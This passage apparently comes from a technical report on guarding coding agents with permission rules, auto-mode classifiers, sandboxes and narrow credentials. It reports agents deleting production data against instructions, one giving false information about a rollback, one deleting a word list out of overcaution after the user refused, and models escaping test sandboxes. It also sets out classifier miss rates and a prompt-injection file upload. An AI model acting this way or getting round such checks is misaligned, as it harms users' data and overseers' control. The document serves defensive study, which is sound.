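AISI also had not explicitly told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the open internet, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions. The case therefore shows how far an agent may go beyond a limit that its operators took for granted, but not how it would have responded to an explicit ban.

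### Misunderstanding, overreach and deliberate disregard

These incidents have at least three possible explanations. In a misunderstanding, the agent is wrong about the request or the situation, and its action would have been acceptable if it had been right. Overreach, in the narrow sense that excludes such mistakes, means the agent understands the request but goes too far. Deliberate disregard would mean that the agent had the instruction, interpreted it correctly, recognised that it applied and broke it anyway.

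The outcome is often the same in all three cases, so a list of deleted files can't show which one occurred. The junction case looks like a misunderstanding because the agent could plausibly have confused two folders for a technical reason. PocketOS seems to combine two explanations, since the agent was apparently wrong about what the volume contained, and nobody had asked it to delete any volume.

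The Replit case most resembles deliberate disregard, since a code freeze leaves little room for interpretation. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account from the conversation so far, which may not describe the process that led to the action. The agent had also just given Lemkin false information about the rollback.

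Larger samples have the same problem. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of their episodes. They attributed another 36% to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, a category they used when no more specific cause explained the episode. Two human experts gave identical causes for only 65% of a sample. In addition, 39% of the overreach episodes also counted as a misreading of the developer's intent.

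One of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents suggests another reason agents break instructions. A developer needed a list of offensive words to build a filter for usernames. The agent objected to the list, asked for permission to delete it, and deleted it even though the developer chose "no". Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the model's safety training led it to override the user. If so, this was a false alarm with unusually bad consequences, but a fault in the harness could also explain why choosing "no" didn't stop the deletion.

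Better evidence would have to come from before the action. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the freeze covered the database and then proposed the deletion, that would suggest it deliberately disregarded the instruction. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Researchers could also rerun the situation many times with one change, such as removing the instruction or labelling the production database more clearly. If the clearer label stopped the deletions, the agent had probably misunderstood which database it was using. Public incident reports rarely contain enough detail for either method.

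Anthropic said in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The deletions described here are consistent with that, because in each one the agent could have been trying to finish its task. Developers need to know the cause to train the behaviour away, since clearer labels would help an agent that misunderstands but do little about one that knowingly skips a safety check. A guardrail can block the deletion whatever the cause.

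## Permission rules and approval prompts

Permission rules can stop a deletion before it starts, because the harness checks them before it carries out a tool call.

### The decision on one tool call

Suppose the agent has repaired auth.ts and now requests `git push`, which sends the change to a shared server. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles the call in this order:

1. It runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or an employer has written to inspect calls. A hook can deny the call, but its approval does not override a deny rule or an ask rule.
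2. If a deny rule matches, the call does not run.
3. If an ask rule matches, the user gets an approval prompt.
4. If an allow rule matches, the call runs without a prompt.
5. If no rule matches, the session's permission mode decides.

A deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for every command of Amazon's cloud tool also blocks a harmless listing command that an allow rule names. When the model chains several commands, an allow rule or a similar exemption has to cover each one, and if any command matches a deny rule, the whole chain is blocked.

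If the user says no to an approval prompt and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model, which continues working. If the user says no without a comment, the model's turn ends.

Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the current documentation, describes six modes for calls that no rule settles:

| Mode | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network access |
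| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands run inside the project, including deletions, and most other commands prompt |
| Plan | The agent can explore and propose changes, but normally cannot edit files until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | A second model reviews calls that could do damage |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies anything that would have needed a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs immediately |

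Deny rules apply in all six permission modes. Interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval because nobody is there to give it.

### What an agent can touch and when it must ask

UT Austin's course slides distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. In Codex, the sandbox mode controls access and the approval policy controls when it asks. The sandbox mode can be read-only, limited to writing in the workspace, or unrestricted. According to OpenAI's documentation, the approval policy has three common values. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't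 ask.

The risk of turning off approval prompts depends on the sandbox. In a read-only sandbox, Codex could inspect a project without asking the user but could not change any files. With unrestricted access, it could delete the project and the user's other files without asking.

Claude Code's permission rules control which tool calls the agent can make and when it must ask for approval first. For example, one rule can deny reading a folder of passwords, and another can require approval for `git push`.

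### Rules that match the text of a command

Permission rules for shell commands have the same weakness as content restrictions because they match text. The user cares about a command's effect, such as deleting files, but many differently worded commands have the same effect. Claude Code handles some of this variation by splitting chained commands and ignoring a fixed set of wrappers around them. It cannot handle all of it because, by Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every possible command whether it would have a given effect.

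A short list of allowed commands is safer than a long list of denied ones. When a deny rule fails to match a command it should block, the command goes on to the next check, which may let it run. If a narrow allow rule doesn't cover a harmless command, the user only gets an unnecessary prompt.

Many users write broad allow rules. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reported that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program run by an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost the same permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff doing the same with Python. One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex without its usual restrictions.

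A UT Austin instructor's slides show students the permission rules from the instructor's own laptop, which allow every shell command except those matching about 20 deny rules meant to catch classic disasters. The instructor justifies this setup by citing habits such as committing and pushing all important work, but warns students not to start with it because the deny list can't block commands it doesn't match.

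When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code stops applying the allow rules that it recognises as letting the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic compiled the list of these rules from real use and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

Rules about files are more reliable when the agent uses the harness's own file tools, because the harness can determine which file a path leads to. If a link inside an allowed folder points to a denied file, Claude Code blocks the read. The check also follows Windows junctions, the kind of link suspected in the loss of 48,218 files. It does not cover files that a running program opens itself.

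### Approval fatigue

Each prompt for a harmless command gives the user a reason to read the next one less closely. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gave this effect, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, as a reason for adding a sandbox to the company's coding tools. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

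A high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. Suppose 970 of 1,000 prompts are for acceptable commands. A user who judges every prompt correctly approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the 30 bad commands. Telling the two apart requires measuring the share of bad commands each one rejects.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so even someone who checked every command carefully would probably reject plans more often than commands.

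Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

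The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what the evaluation was about, and this might have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

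Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode is meant mainly for people who would otherwise bypass the checks.

### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode describes three tiers. The first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with calls that match the user's remaining allow rules. The second lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. Everything else goes to the third tier, a classifier that reviews shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project. The current documentation adds exceptions. For example, edits to the agent's own settings go to the classifier even though those settings are inside the project.

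The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most calls pass and skip the second stage. If the first stage flags a call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The prompts for the two stages differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

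Both stages apply the same criteria. The classifier is prompted to consider a command's real effect and not just its wording, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge what the script does. The classifier first checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. Organisations can edit the two lists and specify which servers and code repositories they trust.

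The classifier sees only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. It withholds tool results because an outsider would plant instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, including both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

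Withholding tool results from the classifier can hide evidence that an action is legitimate. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against prompt injection.

After a denial, the model receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. Three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back approval prompts. In March, Anthropic said an unattended run would end at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

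A user can lift many of the blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a shared branch's history, because it doesn't specify which branch. The classifier also enforces limits stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them each time, so they can be lost when a long session is summarised.

### How often auto mode is wrong

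Anthropic tested the original classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so adding it reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. A false alarm rate of 0.4% means wrongly blocking 40 of the 10,000 calls. Because dangerous calls are so rare, false alarms could still make up most of the blocked calls.

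The 17% is much less certain than the other two final figures, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting a branch, but had wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change awaiting review), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. The request was related to the action but did not cover its consequences. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no version whose benefits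 outweighed its drawbacks.

Later tests used a stronger classifier and different cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The 7% does not replace the 17% for overreach, because these tests used deliberately malicious actions.

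Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every call by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, combine auto mode with deny rules for the most dangerous commands.

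### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which judges requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

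In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The design avoids so many prompts because most of the agent's work happens inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unnoticed, or make a request that looks innocent.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the extra misses were too minor to matter. They also say that people and automated attackers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

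Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the models, and the test shows little about auto mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

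### When the user has not said what is allowed

The results are much worse when a request's scope is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 such requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81%. One reason was that agents made many risky changes by editing project files, which the second tier allows without review.

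In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests to find out why the checkers approve so many actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

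Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). The rates at which they blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions did not differ significantly, so the test provided no good evidence that they could tell the two apart. These percentages do not rank the checkers, because each judged only its own agent's actions.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, and which environment and part of the system, the agent could change. They submitted the same actions to the checkers again:

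| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checker judged the same 24 Claude Code actions three times, giving 54% in the first round, 67% in the second and 42% in the third. Small differences are therefore weak evidence, but the effect of stating the scope is far larger than this variation.

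The agents also improved when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated, and none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. Many of the original errors therefore seem to have occurred because neither the agent nor the checker could have known the scope.

A more capable checker model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

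The study also shows that withholding tool results can increase misses. Across nine models run through the same test procedure, showing the results cut the average miss rate from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated, but did not reduce misses when it was unstated. The drop was largest for cancelling jobs by number, from 60% to 4%, because only the earlier results showed who owned each job. Yang and colleagues did not plant any attacks in those results, so they did not test the risk that led Anthropic to leave tool results out.

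Codex's checker also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

The requests were deliberately ambiguous. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a real user would have to think of them in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could ask when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how many questions that would take, and too many would bring back approval fatigue.

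### Privileges set for each task

Another approach is to turn the scope of a task into rules that software can enforce. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives an agent only the permissions its current task needs, a principle known as least privilege.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, sets conditions on the values that the agent passes to it, and says what to do when it blocks a call. In simplified form, a rule might read:

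allow send_slack_message when recipient = "alice"

Conditions in Progent's rules can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text patterns. Forbid rules take priority over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an explanation and can try something else.

Writing a policy for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

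An attacker could exploit this step by planting an instruction that makes the model propose a dangerous permission. Progent therefore compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy allows anything that the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies without using a language model. If a planted message persuades the model to propose forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the added permission, and the approver can refuse it.

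Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, using GPT-4o both to run the agents and to write the policies. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

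In these tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked none of them, and the results mainly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would have far fewer decisions to make than if every call required approval.

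*Progent* assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants malware. It also doesn't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that using a prompted model to update them creates a new weakness. The solver limits the second problem if the approver makes good decisions, but it can't correct an initial policy that is too broad. If a request to delete old files doesn't specify whose files, a model drafting the policy has no more information than the checkers that Yang and colleagues tested.

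Permission rules are also harder to apply to coding agents than to the office assistants in these tests. A rule for a messaging tool can check the recipient, but a shell tool accepts a whole command as text, so a rule for it has to match that text. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to the coding agent OpenHands, but only for the office tasks, and their method can't control an agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent usually include the shell.

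## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

Unlike a permission rule for shell commands, a sandbox doesn't depend on a command's wording. A sandboxed command can't delete a file outside the area it may change, even when the deletion is inside a test suite.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

Programs access the disk and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides whether to open each file or connection. A sandbox adds restrictions that the kernel applies to a particular program. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sandboxes commands using Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

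*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen's account of his work at OpenAI, explains that each Codex command passes these restrictions on to every program it starts.

On Linux, much of this relies on namespaces, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as isolated environments in which processes have their own version of resources such as the network. Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. The command can connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to approved addresses. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

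Most database tools ignore the proxy, so they fail inside the sandbox even when the user has approved the address. This is inconvenient, but better than letting unfamiliar kinds of traffic through. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a September report from OpenAI that a research agent in a training sandbox had contacted an outside chatbot by a path its network filter did not cover.

OpenAI had to build its own sandbox for Windows because Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Before that, Windows users of Codex had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. Wiesen's first prototype limited file changes effectively, but it controlled the network only by changing settings that programs normally check before connecting. A hostile program could ignore those settings, and so could a benign one with its own networking code. Wiesen calls this protection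 "advisory". Like a written instruction to a model, it worked only if it was followed.

The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account that Codex creates, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setup requires an administrator's permission, which Wiesen had hoped to avoid.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits access to files but not the network, a hijacked agent that can read an SSH key (a file that logs its owner into other computers) can send the key to an attacker. If the sandbox limits the network but not files, the agent can alter a program or settings file that the user's computer will later use outside the sandbox, where the network limit doesn't apply. Anthropic gave both reasons for limiting files and the network together when it introduced its sandbox in 2025.

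Claude Code's default settings rely heavily on the network limit because sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords. Users can block reading of particular files or of everything outside the working folders. Codex can also read files almost anywhere by default, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to make secret files unreadable while still letting the agent change the project.

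Limits on writing are hard to set because some files inside a project, such as editor settings, scripts that run when a terminal starts, and hooks that run when someone saves work to version control, control other programs. An agent that could write to these files could arrange for a command to run later with the user's full access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to many of them, even in a folder the agent may otherwise change. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection for version control data and Codex's own settings.

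Such a list protects only the files that whoever wrote it thought of. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security had found ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. According to the article, the vendors had fixed most of these flaws, but Google had not patched two that it considered hard to exploit.

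Users can also weaken the boundary themselves. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or auto mode's classifier decides, or the command runs without review. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a user who allowed a download tool long ago may also have allowed it to run unsandboxed. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An employer can turn off both fallbacks.

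### Containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox restricts a program within the user's own system, so the agent works on the real project with the tools already installed. A container gives the program its own files and network, but it normally shares the host computer's kernel. An attacker needs a flaw in that kernel or a mistake in the setup to get out. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with a separate kernel, and getting out usually takes a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs it.

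A container or virtual machine can isolate all of Claude Code, including the file tools and hooks that the built-in sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic advises users who bypass permission checks to run the agent this way, because without prompts, only the isolation protects the system.

A container can still be a weak boundary. In a guide, Anthropic rates its process sandbox as good but says a container's strength depends on how the user sets it up. If the user shares a home folder with the container, the agent can reach everything in that folder. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container with the Codex sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including the Codex login.

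Stronger isolation often makes an agent less useful. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a virtual machine that disappears when its session ends, but rejected it because Codex needs to work with the user's actual files and tools. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on the Home editions of Windows.

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its products, according to its May 2026 account. The claude.ai chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the process sandbox because Anthropic assumes that programmers can judge a shell command when the agent needs an exception. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users may not be able to judge such commands.

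Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. That would block deletions like some of those described earlier, but the agent could still ruin a document by overwriting it.

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

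### Keeping credentials out of reach

A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to another system. The agent's sandbox doesn't control what happens on that system. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token to delete data at a cloud provider. A sandbox with no network access would have prevented the deletion, but one that allowed connections to that provider would not have.

A narrow credential limits the damage an agent can do by allowing only what the task needs. For example, an agent can't use a token for one project to delete another project, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's production data couldn't have done so with a token limited to the test environment.

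Credentials should also expire quickly. If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime, it will work for another 45 days on average if it was valid for 90 days, but only another 30 minutes if it was valid for an hour. A short lifetime helps most when the thief has to pass the token to someone else or come back later. It does little to prevent an immediate mistake like the one at PocketOS.

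The safest arrangement is to keep the secret out of the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the session receives a limited credential that works only through a proxy. When the agent pushes a change, the proxy checks this credential, confirms that the change is going to the branch set for the session, and attaches the real token before passing the request to GitHub. Anyone who stole the limited credential couldn't use it to log in to GitHub directly.

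Cowork does something similar on the user's own computer. The user's login stays in the operating system's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token for one session. Cancelling the token does not affect the user's own access.

Claude Code can also mask credentials by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved addresses. This works only for credentials the user has listed, and only if the proxy can decrypt the traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can mask secrets in environment variables, but it has to block access to secret files entirely.

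Masking prevents token theft but not misuse. An agent with a masked token for a cloud provider can still send a request to delete a database, and the proxy will insert the real token if the provider is on the approved list, so the token still needs narrow permissions.

Secrets that the agent reads directly go to the company that runs the model. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the harness has to send the model whatever the agent reads. A user who wants to keep a password on the machine therefore has to block both the agent's file tools and its shell commands from reading it.

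### The same dependency update in four settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a date-formatting library, run the project's tests and propose the change for review. *Tracekit Box* points out that even this small job needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back the work, each of which can also do harm.

Two hypothetical problems show what the restrictions do. In one, the agent tries to delete the wrong folder while removing the old version. In the other, an attacker has tampered with the new version so that its installation script searches the machine for passwords and sends them elsewhere.

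The sandbox in this example has Claude Code's default file limits and no approved network addresses. The virtual machine holds a fresh copy of the project and none of the user's other files. It can reach only the service that supplies packages and a proxy for the site that hosts the code. Its token expires after an hour and allows changes to only one branch.

| Setting | What the mistaken deletion could reach | What the hostile script could reach | Legitimate work lost |
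|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Any file the user can delete | All the user's files and saved passwords, and any site or server the machine can reach | None |
| Approval prompts | The same, if the user approves the deletion | The same, once the user approves the installation | Time spent answering prompts, and progress while the user is away |
| Sandbox without network | Files in the project | Most of the user's files, for reading only, and the project, but nothing outside the machine | Downloading the new version and sending in the change |
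| Virtual machine with a narrow token | The copy of the project, and one branch | The project's code, one branch, and whatever the approved services accept | Tests that need the user's own machine or the company's network, and time for setup |

Approval prompts could prevent the mistaken deletion, because the command might name the wrong folder and an attentive user could notice. They do much less to stop the hostile script, because the user sees a request to install a well-known library, which is what they wanted.

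In the sandbox without network access, the hostile script could run only if the new version were already on the machine. Otherwise the agent couldn't download it, and the job would stay unfinished. The user might then install it by hand in an ordinary terminal, where the script would have all of the user's access, including access to the passwords the sandbox had protected.

The virtual machine lets the agent finish most of the work. The script runs but finds none of the user's passwords. The script could still copy the project's code to any approved service that accepts uploads, which is a reason to use a package service that allows only downloads.

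The agent's proposed change also needs careful review. It may be little more than a new version number for a library, with no sign that the library is malicious. If the reviewer accepts the change, the library will run outside the virtual machine, on other programmers' computers and perhaps on the company's servers.

### Different limits for each step

The sandbox in the table failed at the update because it applied the same limits throughout the job. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for Linux, uses much the same example. Installing packages requires network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. A policy fixed in advance has to either allow both or forbid both for the whole job.

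*Sandlock* also discusses dividing a task into stages so that no stage both handles untrusted material and has network access. This is awkward for package installation because the untrusted material arrives over the network. One solution is to download the package without running anything in it, then cut off the network and run its installation script, although scripts that need to download more files would fail.

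Claude Code can already vary its network limits by command. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists the addresses a command needs, and the classifier reviews both the command and the list. If the classifier approves, the command can reach those addresses until it finishes. In the example, the installation could reach the package service and the tests could not. But the classifier would have little reason to reject the installation, so this approach relies on the package service being unable to receive stolen data.

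Codex's cloud version instead installs packages in a setup stage with network access, then runs the agent offline by default. Codex makes the user's configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a hostile installation script run during setup could have access to both the secrets and the network. Updating a package this way also requires the user to specify the new version beforehand, because an offline agent can't download it later.

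### Fewer prompts

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in use by its own staff. Prompts fell because the agent could run commands inside the sandbox without approval. Claude Code also has a setting that keeps the usual prompts for sandboxed commands, and users who choose it lose most of this reduction.

The figure measures interruptions, not security. The sandbox could improve security by limiting what unreviewed commands can do, and by reducing approval fatigue so that users read the remaining prompts more carefully. The first benefit follows from how a sandbox works. The second is plausible, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught dangerous commands more often early in a session, but a count of prompts doesn't show how carefully anyone read them.

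In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They tend to let it work and step in when something looks wrong, so a sandbox is also useful for limiting the damage the agent can do before they notice.

### When the request comes from the user

The February 2026 phishing exercise, in which an Anthropic employee pasted a colleague's prompt into Claude Code, shows why such a boundary is needed. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

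This rate is very high, but it applies to one prompt, which its author wrote to look routine. It does not measure how often people could trick employees or other prompts would work. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

Anthropic concludes that, because the request came from the user, only limits on the environment would have worked. If the agent can't read the credentials, or can't connect to the attacker's address, it doesn't matter who wrote the request.

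Those limits have to be strict to work in a case like this. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files. In manual mode, a connection to a new address triggers a prompt, but in this exercise the prompt would have gone to the employee who had already trusted the email. A setting that blocks unlisted addresses without a prompt would be safer, though the agent would then fail whenever it needed a new one.

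After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on the company's internal chat service to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that service. The staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Failures of design

Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's account of its sandboxes. He complained that such products are rarely documented thoroughly, and that without thorough documentation he can't tell how far to trust them. The account is particularly useful because it describes several failures in which the sandbox technology worked but the design around it left something out.

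When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. It used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could include hooks, which are commands that run automatically. An attacker who controlled a project could run code on the user's machine before the user had agreed to anything. Researchers reported three vulnerabilities of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings. The built-in sandbox would not have contained these commands, because it doesn't cover hooks.

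In another case, Cowork's network limit allowed the address of Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needs to reach to work at all. The same address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. An outside researcher showed that instructions planted in a user's folder could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The network limit allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list.

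Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so uploads to someone else's account fail. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission to use everything available there. Many programmers need to approve sites such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account and receive files, so the same problem can arise without any mistake by the AI company. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the name of the site and does not read the encrypted traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload.

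Anthropic concludes that custom components are the weakest, because its established isolation software held while the proxy it had built for Cowork failed. But widely used software can fail too. In July 2026, research models got out of OpenAI's test sandboxes through a third-party package service that the sandboxes were allowed to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls meant to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet.

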